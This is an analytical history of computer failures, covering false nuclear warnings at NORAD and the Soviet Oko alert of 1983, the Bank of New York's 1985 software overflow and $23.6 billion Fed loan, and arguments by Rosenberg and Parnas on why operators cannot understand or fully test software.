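Simple arithmetic shows how good the officers' grounds for doubt were. The display showed an attack when there was none about 2.5 times a year, the middle of NORAD's rough estimate. The chance of a Soviet attack in any year is purely an assumption, set here at 1 in 1,000. We also assume that a real attack would always appear on the display.

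In 1,000 such years, the display would show about 2,500 false attacks and one real one. Before anyone checks a sensor, the odds that a warning is real are about 1 to 2,500. An officer who has only the display should treat the warning as very probably false, however alarming it looks, because attacks are so much rarer than faults. People who judge a warning only by how convincing it looks ignore what statisticians call the base rate, the underlying frequency of an event.

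Now add two sensors, such as a satellite and a radar, and assume that each would miss a real attack 1% of the time. If they fail independently of each other, both will miss the same attack 1% of 1% of the time, or once in 10,000 attacks. When there is no attack, both are almost always silent. Silence from both is therefore about 10,000 times as likely without an attack as with one, and the odds shrink accordingly:

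1/2,500 × 1/10,000 = 1/25,000,000

Both the 1% and the 1 in 1,000 are assumptions. The absence of a detection is evidence against an attack only once the sensor has had time to detect a missile. BMEWS would detect nothing in the first minutes of a real attack by intercontinental missiles.

The multiplication is valid only if the sensors fail for unrelated reasons. If whatever blinds one always blinds the other, the second adds no information, and the odds are 1 to 250,000. Even a small overlap raises the odds considerably. If a common cause disables both sensors in one attack out of 1,000, and they otherwise fail independently, the odds are about 1 to 2.3 million, eleven times higher than with full independence.

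A single cause could plausibly affect several sources of warning at once. An enemy planning a surprise attack would want to blind the satellites and the radars together. A computer fault could also affect more than one source. SAC received the BMEWS data only through NORAD, so one fault there could have affected both the warning and the data that an officer needed to check it.

Tension raises the base rate of attack. Suppose that officers in a crisis put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 for that day, rather than for that year. False messages still appear about once every 146 days, so the chance of one on any given day is 1 in 146. Judging by the display alone, the odds that an attack is real are then about 1 to 6.8.

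| Assumed chance of attack | Display alone | Two silent sensors, independent | Two silent sensors that always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 to 2,500 | 1 to 25 million | 1 to 250,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 a day | 1 to 6.8 | 1 to 68,000 | 1 to 680 |

At odds of 1 to 680, an attack is still unlikely, but it is more than 36,000 times as likely as at odds of 1 to 25 million. The officer would see the same screen and the same silent sensors in both cases. A commander who fears losing the whole bomber force might reasonably find odds of 1 to 680 too high to ignore.

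### Warnings in a crisis

Borning made the same point without the numbers. He agreed with most other reviewers that the United States had not come close to launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980. Officers had time to notice that a computer was wrong, and two independent warning systems were very unlikely to raise a false alert together. But he argued that in a time of great tension or conventional war, officers would be less ready to blame a warning on computer error.

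His example came from the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. US headquarters in Europe received four reports: unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down over Syria, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that together they might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for a single massive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The jets were swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had come down with mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. The reports seemed to confirm one another, but none provided a way to check whether another was true.

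The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the nearest the record comes to a test under high alert. Sagan, a political scientist, searched formerly classified archives for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a series of close calls behind what had looked like a good safety record. On 25 October, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence of a military site. The figure was a bear, but the shot set off alarms elsewhere, and an air base in Wisconsin sounded the wrong one, which meant that war might have begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, operators at a radar station mistook a satellite for a missile heading from Cuba towards Florida just as someone loaded a test tape that simulated an attack, so two harmless events looked like independent confirmation of a real one.

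Sagan was testing two theories of accidents. Optimists hold that well-run organisations with enough training and backup equipment can make dangerous technology extremely safe. Pessimists hold that in complex, fast-moving systems, small failures will eventually combine in ways nobody planned for. Sagan found the kind of accident the pessimists predict even in nuclear forces, where the optimists' theory ought to hold because military discipline is strict and everyone involved has the strongest possible reason to avoid an accident. He thought that common sense, restraint on the other side and luck had prevented the worst.

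The cases are good evidence that such combinations happen, but weaker evidence of how close any of them came to war, which depends on how many more people would have had to make a mistake. The official on the runway fits neither theory neatly. An optimist can count him as part of a system that worked, much as the senators counted the officers of June 1980. Sagan saw him as an individual who happened to act sensibly, with no guarantee that the next one would.

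### The Soviet alert of 26 September 1983

Soviet radars could detect American missiles only after they rose above the horizon, which left the country's leaders perhaps 15 minutes. A new set of satellites called Oko ("eye") could extend that to about 30. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) used orbital mechanics and public information to work out how the system worked. Nine satellites took turns watching the American missile fields from as high as 32,000 km above northern Europe. They viewed the fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the Earth, so a rising missile would soon appear against black space. At that angle, light also passed through more of the atmosphere, which absorbed most of the sunlight reflected by clouds and the ground. The atmosphere hid the missile too for roughly its first minute, a delay the designers accepted in order to reduce false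 alarms.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Oko reported a launch from the United States, then four more. The satellite on watch was Cosmos 1382. Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, lay on a straight line between the satellite and the sun. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds above Malmstrom reflected sunlight straight into the infrared sensors, as clouds can near an equinox. Because the clouds were high, there was also less air to absorb the light. They admit this explanation is a guess, but the alignment supports it, as does the Soviet decision the following year to station another satellite over the eastern Atlantic. That satellite viewed the same fields from a very different angle, so sunlight would be unlikely to cause false alarms in both at once.

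Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the centre near Moscow that checked Oko's warnings. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he remembered a howling siren and a red screen that read "launch". The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", and after the fifth missile its message changed to "missile strike". He sat still for a few seconds, then rang the duty officer at army headquarters and reported that the system had malfunctioned, though he told the BBC that he had put the odds at 50-50. When nothing had exploded 23 minutes later, he knew he had been right.

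Over the years, Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alert. He understood that the United States would begin a war only with a massive attack, so five missiles made no sense. The signal had also passed 28 or 29 levels of checking, which he was not sure was possible under the conditions that night. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports from an interview with *The Washington Post* that he knew the system had flaws and decided in less than five minutes, relying largely on a guess and "a funny feeling in my gut".

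He was right to distrust the computer's confidence. Borning noted that when the BMEWS radar mistakenly detected the rising moon as a massive missile attack in 1960, the system reported the attack with 99.9% certainty. Such a figure can measure how well a signal fits what the programmers expected of a missile, but it can't account for causes they never thought of, such as the moon or a mirror-like cloud.

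According to a study by Chatham House, a London research institute, Petrov checked the readings of other Oko satellites and found that they agreed. That is puzzling if the satellites took turns. If other satellites did agree, their agreement was poor confirmation, because satellites of the same design looking from much the same direction could be dazzled by the same clouds. NORAD's figures allow the odds to be calculated, but nobody could have done this for Petrov because Oko was too new to have a settled rate of false alarms.

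Petrov was probably not the only safeguard against war, although journalists often say that he saved the world. In his own account in the BBC article, he reported the launches to his superiors as a malfunction, but the article also states that he decided not to report them. Its statement that protocol called for retaliation is doubtful too. Podvig, who believes Petrov's account and admires what he did, counts at least three levels of command above Petrov that would have assessed the warning. He also argues that Soviet forces were not prepared to launch on a warning alone. At most, he argues, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command, which made the forces ready to retaliate, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. In *False alarms and incidents* (Podvig, 2025), he insists that such accidents can be understood only in the context of a country's nuclear doctrine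 and chain of command. Chatham House likewise describes the Soviet posture as launching under attack, while stressing how little margin for error there was that autumn.

The sources conflict over how far the warning travelled. Petrov told *The Washington Post* that an alert had gone to the general staff automatically. Forden and colleagues consider this possible, since headquarters was apparently phoning him for information. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an undated list on the website GlobalSecurity.org that gives few sources, says the false signal never left the warning system's own command post. In PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a Russian account, the retired general Vasily Lata says that Oko was still being tested and not yet connected to the command system. Forden and colleagues wrote that the Soviet Union had brought Oko into that system earlier in the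 year.

PIR Center also lists inconsistencies in Petrov's interviews. In some, the operators watching the monitors helped him decide by reporting that they saw no missiles, while in others the rules forbade him to use their reports. He described a red button at his post that had no wires attached, but Lata says there was no button. Petrov gave various reasons for leaving the army, including his wife's health. According to PIR Center, the army discharged him for talking about the incident without permission, which is hard to reconcile with his statement to the BBC that he kept silent for ten years. The article is hardly neutral, since it calls the Western publicity propaganda and relies on letters from one retired general. But its main point, that a duty officer did not decide whether to launch, agrees with Podvig's account.

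Petrov probably did not prevent a war single-handed, but he could not know that, and he correctly judged the computer to be wrong when confirming the alarm would have been safer for him. He thought the Soviet Union had been lucky to have him on shift, because he had a civilian education, while his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. Chatham House reports that he was filling in for a sick colleague.

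Other Soviet officers had made a fatal misjudgment that month. On 1 September, a fighter pilot shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Controllers on the ground had mistaken it for an American reconnaissance aircraft. The pilot reported seeing flashing lights, but this did not alarm the controllers, and they told him to fire. People were involved at every stage of that decision, and they had far more time than Petrov did.

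Historians disagree about how close the superpowers were to war that autumn. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) uses Warsaw Pact archives to challenge the familiar story that a NATO exercise in November nearly provoked a Soviet attack.

### What alarms that ended well can prove

Since no false alert has led to a nuclear launch, some analysts conclude that the danger was never great. Tertrais (2017) reviewed the supposed close calls since 1945 in *"On The Brink"—Really?* and argued that none had come near to nuclear war. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, the defence consultant Peter Huessy called claims of a near miss in 1979 and 1980 "greatly exaggerated". He pointed out that no missile attack conference had ever taken place and that American procedure requires two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. Huessy was defending land-based missiles against critics who cite the false alerts as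 a reason to scrap them. By contrast, Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* concludes from the same history that the world has been lucky and that individuals have several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol.

The false alerts could have ended safely by luck, so counting good outcomes cannot show what prevented war. If each of the four American false alerts of 1979 and 1980 had carried an even chance of ending in a launch, all four would still have ended safely one time in 16. Nobody believes the chance was that high, but that belief rests on what people know about the procedures, not on the number of alerts. Even a longer safe record would not rule out a serious risk. At 2.5 a year, NORAD's equipment would send out 50 false messages in 20 years. If each carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, there would still be a 61% chance of getting through all 50 unharmed, even though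 a risk of that size would mean a catastrophe about every 40 years on average.

The record is also incomplete. Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, observes that governments have strong incentives to hide nuclear close calls, and that people occasionally have reason to exaggerate them. He concludes that the known cases can help set a lower limit on the risk but cannot give a precise estimate. Borning, for example, writing four years after Petrov's alert, could not find out whether the Soviet warning system had ever failed. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* now lists several earlier failures. In January 1978, staff at the Irkutsk radar site, preparing for a visit by a senior Communist Party official, ran a simulated missile strike that went out as a real warning. In March 1979, a crew put a backup computer into live operation before anyone had confirmed that a test trajectory was disconnected.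 If the list is right, this Soviet failure came eight months before NORAD's similar alert in November.

The number of independent safeguards left when an alarm ended is a better guide to the risk of war than the outcome. On 3 June 1980, these included the sensors' own data, NORAD's assessment and the president, whom nobody had yet called. In September 1983, they included the ground radars, the higher headquarters and, if Podvig is right, a doctrine of waiting for explosions before retaliating. By that measure, war was unlikely on either night.

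Safeguards can disappear. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a scientific rocket from Norway that looked like an American submarine missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Forden and colleagues believe that the Oko satellites helped calm the Russian leadership by showing no launches from the American missile fields. Five years later, most of those satellites had failed or were drifting out of control, and the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that the system could work for at most 17 hours a day. During the remaining hours, the president would have had no satellite evidence against a similar alarm.

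## How did a software fault leave the Bank of New York $23.6 billion in debt overnight?

In the market for US government debt, computers moved money without anyone approving each payment, whereas a false missile count did no damage until somebody acted on it. On Thursday 21 November 1985, the Bank of New York's part of that system broke down while everyone else's kept running. The breakdown, rather than bad loans or foolish trades, left the bank owing more than $20 billion to the New York Fed by 2:15 that afternoon. The New York Fed is one of the twelve regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

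### Payment on delivery

Treasury securities are the bonds, notes and bills that the US government sells to borrow money. Investors trade them until they mature, when the government repays whoever holds them. By the early 1980s, most existed only as entries in computer accounts.

The big Wall Street brokers had clearing banks handle these entries. A clearing bank received the securities its customers bought, delivered those they sold, and made and collected the payments. In *Discount Window Lending*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond paper, Ennis and Price (2015) count the Bank of New York as one of four institutions that cleared most Treasury trades for the major brokers.

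The securities travelled over Fedwire, the Fed's electronic network, which worked by payment on delivery. Take a broker that has bought $10 million of Treasury notes from a dealer and sold them on to a pension fund:

1. The dealer's bank sends the notes over Fedwire to the Bank of New York, which clears for the broker.
2. At the same moment, the Fed's computer takes $10 million out of the Bank of New York's account at the Fed and pays it to the dealer's bank.
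3. The Bank of New York looks up where the notes must go and sends them to the pension fund's bank.
4. The Fed's computer takes $10 million from the pension fund's bank and pays it to the Bank of New York.

Between steps 2 and 4, the Bank of New York is $10 million down. If its account started at zero, it has a daylight overdraft, a negative balance at the central bank that a bank normally clears by the end of the day. On an ordinary day the bank sent securities out about as fast as they came in, so each overdraft was brief.

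Payment on delivery protects the seller, who never has to give up securities before getting the money, but it leaves the clearing bank in debt until step 3 is completed. If step 3 fails while other banks keep sending securities, every delivery adds to the debt and nothing reduces it. Two thousand deliveries of $10 million each would produce an overdraft of $20 billion.

### From Wednesday to Friday

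Ennis and Price reconstructed the failure from newspaper reports and testimony to Congress by the bank's chairman, J. Carter Bacot, and the New York Fed's president, Gerald Corrigan. In 1986 the Fed printed Corrigan's testimony as *Statement to Congress, December 12, 1985*.

On Wednesday 20 November, the Bank of New York handled a record volume of transfers. Early the next morning it told the New York Fed that it was still finishing Wednesday's work and would not be ready for Thursday's transfers until later that morning. The message looked routine. Federal Reserve chairman Volcker (1985) told Congress in *Statement by Paul A. Volcker* that computer interruptions at banks were not unusual and typically caused delays of minutes or hours.

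Recently installed software had failed when it reached 32,000 transactions and damaged the bank's database of accounts and transactions. The bank normally used that database to tell the Fed where to send each incoming security. Without it, the bank was paying for billions of dollars of other people's bonds that it could not deliver.

The New York Fed learned at about 11:30 a.m. that the bank had a software problem, but it didn't learn until the afternoon that the problem was stopping the bank from passing securities on. By 2:15 p.m. the overdraft had passed $20 billion. The bank said it expected to be working again between 6 and 7 p.m., but at 8:30 p.m. it was still processing very little, and the overdraft was close to $30 billion, about twice the bank's total assets.

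The New York Fed kept Fedwire open late, until 1:30 a.m. for securities and 2:15 a.m. for money. This gave the bank time to deliver what securities it could and borrow in the markets, which together cut the debt by about $6 billion. When the money wire closed, the bank borrowed $22.6 billion from the discount window, through which the Fed lends to banks against collateral. It was the largest such loan the Fed had ever made, more than three times what Continental Illinois, a deeply troubled bank, had borrowed at its peak the year before.

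Nearly a day after its first message to the Fed, the bank was still miscalculating how much it owed. Its account ended the night another $1 billion overdrawn, which brought the total to $23.6 billion.

On Friday the bank was still not fully working and had run up another $2 billion of debt by 11 a.m. The New York Fed then stopped accepting securities for the bank's account for about an hour and a half. Later that day the bank fixed its computer problems and repaid the Fed.

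The loan carried interest at 7.5% a year, so one night cost:

$22.6 billion × 0.075 ÷ 365 ≈ $4.64 million

The bank paid a higher, penalty rate on the extra $1 billion. A rate of 10%, for example, would have added about $270,000 and brought the bill to $4.9 million. This is close to the $5 million reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Tells of $30-Billion Bank ‘Glitch’*, on the December hearing.

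The interest rate on the main loan was lower than the rate banks were charging one another that day. Each half a percentage point of difference saved the bank about $310,000. Volcker said that the bank's other dealings with the Fed cancelled out this subsidy, but he called the result fortuitous. He added that the bank also had to finance about $25 billion of securities overnight without receiving any interest on them.

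The bank could owe one and a half times its assets and survive because it held Treasury securities worth roughly as much as it owed, and buyers were waiting to pay for them. It was short of cash for a night but could eventually pay its debts.

### What overflowed?

Many retellings say the failure came at exactly 32,768 transactions and blame a 16-bit counter. Each bit is either 0 or 1, so sixteen bits can form 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different patterns. An unsigned counter has no negative numbers and uses these patterns to count from 0 to 65,535. A signed counter uses half of them for negative numbers, so its range is −32,768 to 32,767.

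When either kind of counter is full, adding one returns it to its lowest number, much as a car's mileage counter goes from 99,999 to 00,000. This is called an overflow. The table compares both kinds with a 32-bit counter, which can count into the billions.

| Transactions counted | Signed 16-bit counter | Unsigned 16-bit counter | 32-bit counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,767 | 32,767 | 32,767 | 32,767 |
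| 32,768 | −32,768 | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| 32,769 | −32,767 | 32,769 | 32,769 |
| 65,535 | −1 | 65,535 | 65,535 |
| 65,536 | 0 | 0 | 65,536 |
| 65,537 | 1 | 1 | 65,537 |

Suppose a program uses the count to choose where in a file to store each transaction. With a signed counter, it will try to put transaction 32,768 at position −32,768, which does not exist. It may then stop or overwrite other data, and either could corrupt the database.

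Other software has certainly failed at this limit. SRI International's *Illustrative Risks to the Public*, a list of computer failures kept by the computer scientist Peter Neumann, includes a 2004 vote count in Broward County, Florida. The software reached 32,767 in a signed 16-bit field and began to count backwards.

The same list gives "prog counter overflow" as the cause of the bank's failure, but the entry is a single line and puts the overdraft at $32 billion, which matches none of the official figures. In an earlier edition, *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems*, Neumann (2008) warned that some of the incidents needed further study.

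"Money, Money, Money", a chapter of Gregory Rawlins's book *Moths to the Flame*, gives the most detailed explanation. In this account, the bank's system saved incoming transactions in a file whenever it was too busy to process them. A counter set the position of each transaction in the file, and after about 65,000 it restarted from zero. This was harmless as long as the system had already processed the transactions at the start of the file. On the day of the failure it had fallen behind, so new transactions overwrote old ones that were still waiting. Other parts of the program could count into the billions and did not allow for the counter restarting.

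If 70,000 transactions had arrived before the system processed any, for instance, the last 4,464 would have replaced the first 4,464. The Fed's computers would still have charged the bank for all 70,000, but the bank would have had no record of where to send the lost ones.

This explains clearly how a bank could lose track of its deliveries, but the evidence for it is weak. The chapter cites no source for it and dates the debt of more than $23 billion to the close of business on Wednesday, a day too early. It also says that transactions arrived unrecorded for an hour and a half, which may be a confused account of the 90 minutes on Friday when the Fed kept transactions out.

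An unsigned counter, with its limit of 65,000, would still work at 32,000, so it can't explain the figure that Ennis and Price report. A signed counter fits that figure much better, if a witness or reporter shortened 32,768 to 32,000, and is probably the right explanation. But the software would have failed at the same point, without an overflow, if a programmer had set aside room for only 32,000 entries. There is good evidence only that new software failed at about 32,000 transactions and that the bank's database was damaged.

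Whatever the exact mechanism, the fault depended on volume, so any test with fewer transactions would have missed it. Lederberg advised letting experience validate a program, but Wednesday's volume was a record, so replaying any earlier day's transactions would probably have shown the software working correctly.

### Why nobody refused the securities

The Bank of New York could not refuse the deliveries because the transfer process had no step at which the receiving bank could reject them. Lacker (2003), in *Payment System Disruptions and the Federal Reserve Following September 11, 2001*, explains that on Fedwire the sender of a security starts the transfer, and the payment follows immediately.

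The New York Fed could have blocked the deliveries on Thursday, and Volcker told Congress why it didn't. The sellers were counting on the money and would have been short of cash without it. Their banks would presumably have had to overdraw their own accounts, and some of those banks would have come to the Fed for loans. By paying, the Fed kept the whole shortage at one bank that it knew to be reputable and from which it held good collateral. Volcker thought that closing a key clearing operation in the middle of a day would cause confusion and might, at worst, start "a chain reaction of losses".

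Friday's brief stoppage supports Volcker's claim that a blockage at one clearing bank spreads. Corrigan testified that few people in the market knew about the stoppage for the first hour or so, but that it still produced "a backup in the willingness and ability" of some other firms to transfer securities among themselves. This doesn't show that anyone would have lost money, because firms can recover from a backup of an hour or two. A stoppage lasting all of Thursday would have strained the market much more, and the Fed had good reason to avoid one.

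The same bank had the opposite problem in September 2001, when the attack on the World Trade Center damaged its communications. In ordinary Fedwire payments, the bank sending the money starts the transfer. The Bank of New York could not send many of its payments but kept receiving other banks' money, so cash piled up in its account and the rest of the banking system ran short. At one point the bank was reportedly $100 billion behind on its payments. In both cases the harm came from outgoing transfers failing while incoming ones continued automatically.

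Lacker wrote that the Fed's rules on daylight overdrafts made its overnight lending in 2001 "virtually preordained", and much the same is true of 1985. The Fed's computers lent the Bank of New York $20 billion one delivery at a time, as the rules of Fedwire required, without anyone at the New York Fed deciding that Thursday to make the loan. By the time officials understood what was happening, most of the debt already existed, and after the wires closed they could choose only the terms on which to carry it overnight. Years earlier, people who expected overdrafts to last minutes had left the bigger decision, whether to lend at all, to a formal rule.

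Wiener's argument about time applies here too. The New York Fed had a switch that could stop the deliveries, but it learned what was wrong only after the debt was enormous, and stopping them would have hurt other firms. Unlike a missile launch, the mistake could be reversed, because the securities were still in the bank's account the next morning.

### "Fail-safe"

Volcker did not want Congress to over-dramatise the failure. The Fed had dealt with it under its existing arrangements, he said, and "in that sense the system did, in this instance, prove 'fail-safe'". The loan had been fully secured, and the market had operated with minimal disruption. His verdict resembles the senators' view that the system as a whole had worked during the false missile alerts.

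A few pages earlier in the same statement, Volcker had said that no mechanical system could be both fail-safe and commercially viable, because it would cost too much. That is consistent with his later remark only if "the system" there includes the Fed. Engineers call a device fail-safe if it falls into a harmless state when it breaks, as a train's brakes clamp on when they lose air pressure. The bank's software instead broke in a way that let the debt grow all day, and this was safe because the Fed had no practical limit on what it could lend.

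Ennis and Price object to relying on such a lender because of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the losses. A broker who knows that the Fed will always step in has no reason to pay more for a reliable clearing bank or to demand a discount from an unreliable one. Unreliable clearing banks therefore lose little business, so they spend too little on backup sites, testing, security and training, and failures happen more often than they should.

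A hypothetical backup system costs $3 million a year and would prevent a failure that otherwise happens once every five years. If the Fed lends overnight at 7.5%, each failure costs the bank about $5 million, or an average of $1 million a year, so the backup isn't worth buying. Without the Fed's help, each failure might cost the bank $50 million in claims and lost customers, or $10 million a year, and the backup would save it $7 million a year.

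One remedy is a penalty rate, which both Volcker and Corrigan favoured for failures of this kind. In the example, the interest on a $22.6 billion loan would have to reach $15 million a night, an annual rate of about 24%, before the backup paid for itself, so a penalty of a point or two above the market rate would change very little. Volcker also told Congress that competition pushed banks to minimise their costs, and that the Fed, as their regulator, had to apply pressure in the other direction.

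The Fed cannot solve the problem just by announcing that it will not help next time, because once a failure has happened, lending is the cheapest way to limit the damage, and every bank knows this beforehand. Economists call it time inconsistency when the policy that looks best in advance no longer looks best when it is time to carry it out.

Ennis and Price question whether the Fed had good grounds to intervene at all. The usual justification is an externality, meaning harm to people who never agreed to the risk. But they argue that everyone in a clearing system has contracts with the others and could in principle negotiate who pays when a delivery fails, as a carmaker does with a parts supplier. If so, some software failures may be acceptable in exchange for cheaper clearing, and the Fed's help amounts to a subsidy from outsiders.

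This argument is stronger for risks the parties can see. Brokers can compare fees and ask about backup sites, but they could hardly have bargained over a 32,000-transaction limit in new software when even the bank had evidently not noticed it. They also had only about four large clearing banks to choose from. There is no evidence that the Bank of New York tested too little because it expected a rescue, which would have been a bold assumption when the Fed had never made so large a loan. The moral hazard argument is more convincing for the years after 1985, when every clearing bank had seen what the Fed would do.

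### Other errors in bank computers

The New York Fed, which rescued the bank, had unexplained computer errors of its own. The GAO's *Control Improvements Needed in Accounting for Treasury Securities* (1984) found 15 incorrect payments on maturing securities between January 1981 and March 1983, totalling $2.7 million. The New York Fed had overpaid banks in ten cases and underpaid them in five. It did not know about 12 of the errors until the Treasury pointed out that the accounts did not balance, sometimes nearly three months later. In 13 cases, the banks that received the wrong amount had not reported it.

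Some of the errors arose because Sigma, the computer system that let banks transfer securities directly, occasionally duplicated or lost a transaction. Nobody at the New York Fed could explain why. An official also could not adequately explain why a daily end-of-day check designed to catch such errors had missed them. By the time the GAO reported, the New York Fed had replaced Sigma with a system that looked for duplicates, which may have fixed the fault without anyone finding it.

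The GAO also found an example of what Weizenbaum had described in 1972. The New York Fed kept its master record of securities accounts, with an average daily balance of more than $574 billion, on a system dating from the late 1960s. The Fed had no written specifications for the programs and no description of the data they used, only a general overview. Its internal auditors had asked for full documentation in October 1980, but nobody had acted on the request. On 21 of the 27 days the GAO examined, the system's total differed from the daily check by between $20,000 and $2.5 billion. Staff took more than four months to explain two of the differences adequately.

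But the consequences Weizenbaum feared did not occur here. The Federal Reserve Board replied that staff had corrected all 15 payments, 14 of them before the audit, and that the total loss was $200. The records were too poor for the GAO to confirm that there had been only 15 errors. Still, the New York Fed seems to have kept effective control of a system it understood badly, largely because it had plenty of time, whereas the Bank of New York had only hours. In one case, New York Fed staff entered a corrected transaction twice on 1 October 1982 and removed the duplicate on 27 December, three days before the Treasury bill matured.

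Commercial banks had similar trouble. In December 1987 a computer fault at First Interstate Bank of California delayed the posting of about $2 billion in transactions by a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *All’s Well After $2-Billion Snaf by Bank’s Computer* (1987). Staff corrected it before many customers' cheques could bounce, but the bank was still looking for the cause the following week. SRI International's list includes a British bank that paid out an extra £2 billion in half an hour, and a $2 billion mistake made when someone reran a test tape on a live system, much as NORAD's test attack had reached its live screens. According to *Moths to the Flame*, the Federal Reserve counted more than seventy computer errors in 1985 that made it hard for American banks to balance their books.

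These errors threatened money and markets rather than lives. Neumann's list marks failures that killed people with an exclamation mark and those that could have with an asterisk. The Bank of New York's entry has only a dollar sign for the money and an "f" for the flaw. Accounting errors can still ruin people when an institution trusts its computer's records over their word, as the British Post Office did with its Horizon system.

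## Why could operators not understand their computers in time?

On 3 June 1980, NORAD gave the all clear three minutes after false missile warnings appeared at SAC, but engineers took four days to trace the error to a multiplexer. Staff at the Bank of New York knew early on Thursday 21 November 1985 that their system was running late, but nearly a day later they still could not work out how much the bank owed. Around the time of these failures, several computer scientists and a sociologist proposed explanations for why people fail to understand their computers in time, though these fit some of the cases much better than others.

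### Clear to the clerk, opaque to the analyst

Ronni Rosenberg finished her MIT master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980), under Weizenbaum's supervision five months before NORAD's chip failed. She argued that whether a computer system is incomprehensible depends on who is using it, what for, and how well it has to work. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but hopelessly complex to the analysts who try to modify it. She counted the people who choose, design, maintain and use the machines as part of the system, so she did not expect tidier code to solve the problem.

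Like Weizenbaum, she thought that people could follow even a very large program if it rested on an explicit theory, as the calculus program MACSYMA did. She contrasted MACSYMA with the Bank of America's computer system, which she dated to the late 1960s (Weizenbaum recalled a date nearer 1960, if he meant the same system). Its designers discovered that no organised set of rules fully governed the bank's work. Staff had successfully handled unusual transactions informally, case by case. To write the programs, the designers had to set down rules, which changed the work the system was supposed to copy and took away some of the staff's freedom to make exceptions.

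Her other example was the federal Social Security system, which its designers had not built to be modified reliably. She admitted that the obvious advice, to leave such a system alone, is little use in practice, because people often discover what needs changing only after they have come to depend on the system.

The most original part of the thesis links incomprehensibility to trust. People who cannot follow how a computer reached its output must either accept it or do the work themselves, which is usually too expensive. Rosenberg quoted John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, who thought it simple economics that a well-paid man cannot spend a week doing by hand what a computer does in five minutes. She replied that unjustified dependence on computers is unacceptable in military command. Such trust is forced, because the users never examined any evidence that the system deserved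 it.

Rosenberg argued mostly from other writers' work and offered little evidence of her own. She did not measure how often users accept wrong output. She reported, with only the word "Hearsay" as a footnote, that a vice-president of the computer maker Burroughs thought incomprehensible systems were the industry's most serious problem.

The false alerts fit only part of her account. SAC's officers could not check the BMEWS radar data and had to rely on NORAD's version, which is forced trust in her sense. But they did not believe the numbers. She overlooked their third choice, which was to compare the display with a source that did not depend on the same computer. The bank had no such choice once its database was damaged, and it could hardly sort a record day's deliveries by hand.

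### Why one passed test says little about the next input

On 28 June 1985, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Pentagon on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles, better known as "Star Wars". He did not oppose military work, and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. He sent eight short essays with his resignation. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains these essays and explains why he thought nobody would ever be able to trust the program.

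Parnas began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. Continuous functions describe most mechanical and electrical products, so a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. If a beam bends two centimetres under ten tonnes and four under twenty, an engineer can be confident about how far it will bend under fifteen. A program, however, jumps between separate states, so its behaviour at one input need not resemble its behaviour at the next.

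Engineers could still trust such a system if they were able to test every state, as they did with the simple switching devices that came before computers. With software they can't. Take a program that accepts two numbers of 32 bits each. The number of possible pairs is:

2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹

Testing every state of a program with 2^64 possible states would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second. Computer hardware also has an enormous number of states, but manufacturers build it from many copies of small circuits, and they can test one of those exhaustively. Programs seldom have this repetitive structure. Parnas accepted that dividing a program into small, well-organised parts helps, but he thought that the human mind could not take in all the conditions created by their interactions.

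Parnas could have used the Bank of New York's failure, five months after his resignation, to illustrate software's lack of continuity. The bank's software had handled every smaller number of transactions but failed at about 32,000, and its earlier behaviour gave no warning. NORAD's chip fits his argument less exactly, because he was writing about design mistakes and the chip was a broken part. But the lack of continuity made the fault far more alarming. A slightly damaged part in an analogue gauge will often move the needle only slightly, whereas one wrong bit in NORAD's message changed the number of missiles reported from zero to 200.

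Testing can still be useful despite Parnas's argument. If a program has a fixed chance *p* of failing on any given day, its chance of running for *n* days without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *n* is greater than about 3/*p*. So 3,000 days without a failure, or about twelve years of trading, would be good evidence that the program fails on fewer than one day in 1,000. Nobody has to understand the program to draw this conclusion, but it applies to future days only if they resemble the days already tested, and the bank's record Wednesday was unlike them.

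A defence against nuclear attack would have no routine use from which people could learn. Parnas wrote that military software becomes reliable only through repairs in the field. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Nobody would have time to make such repairs during a missile attack.

Defenders of the project had serious arguments that the software could be built. The Eastport Study Group, which advised the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible if the Pentagon changed the design of the whole system. The group wanted many battle stations that coordinated only loosely, so that programmers could write and test a smaller program for each. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a famously troublesome operating system at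 IBM, told Congress he saw no reason existing techniques could not produce the software. Others pointed to the American telephone network, which ran on millions of lines of code and rarely failed.

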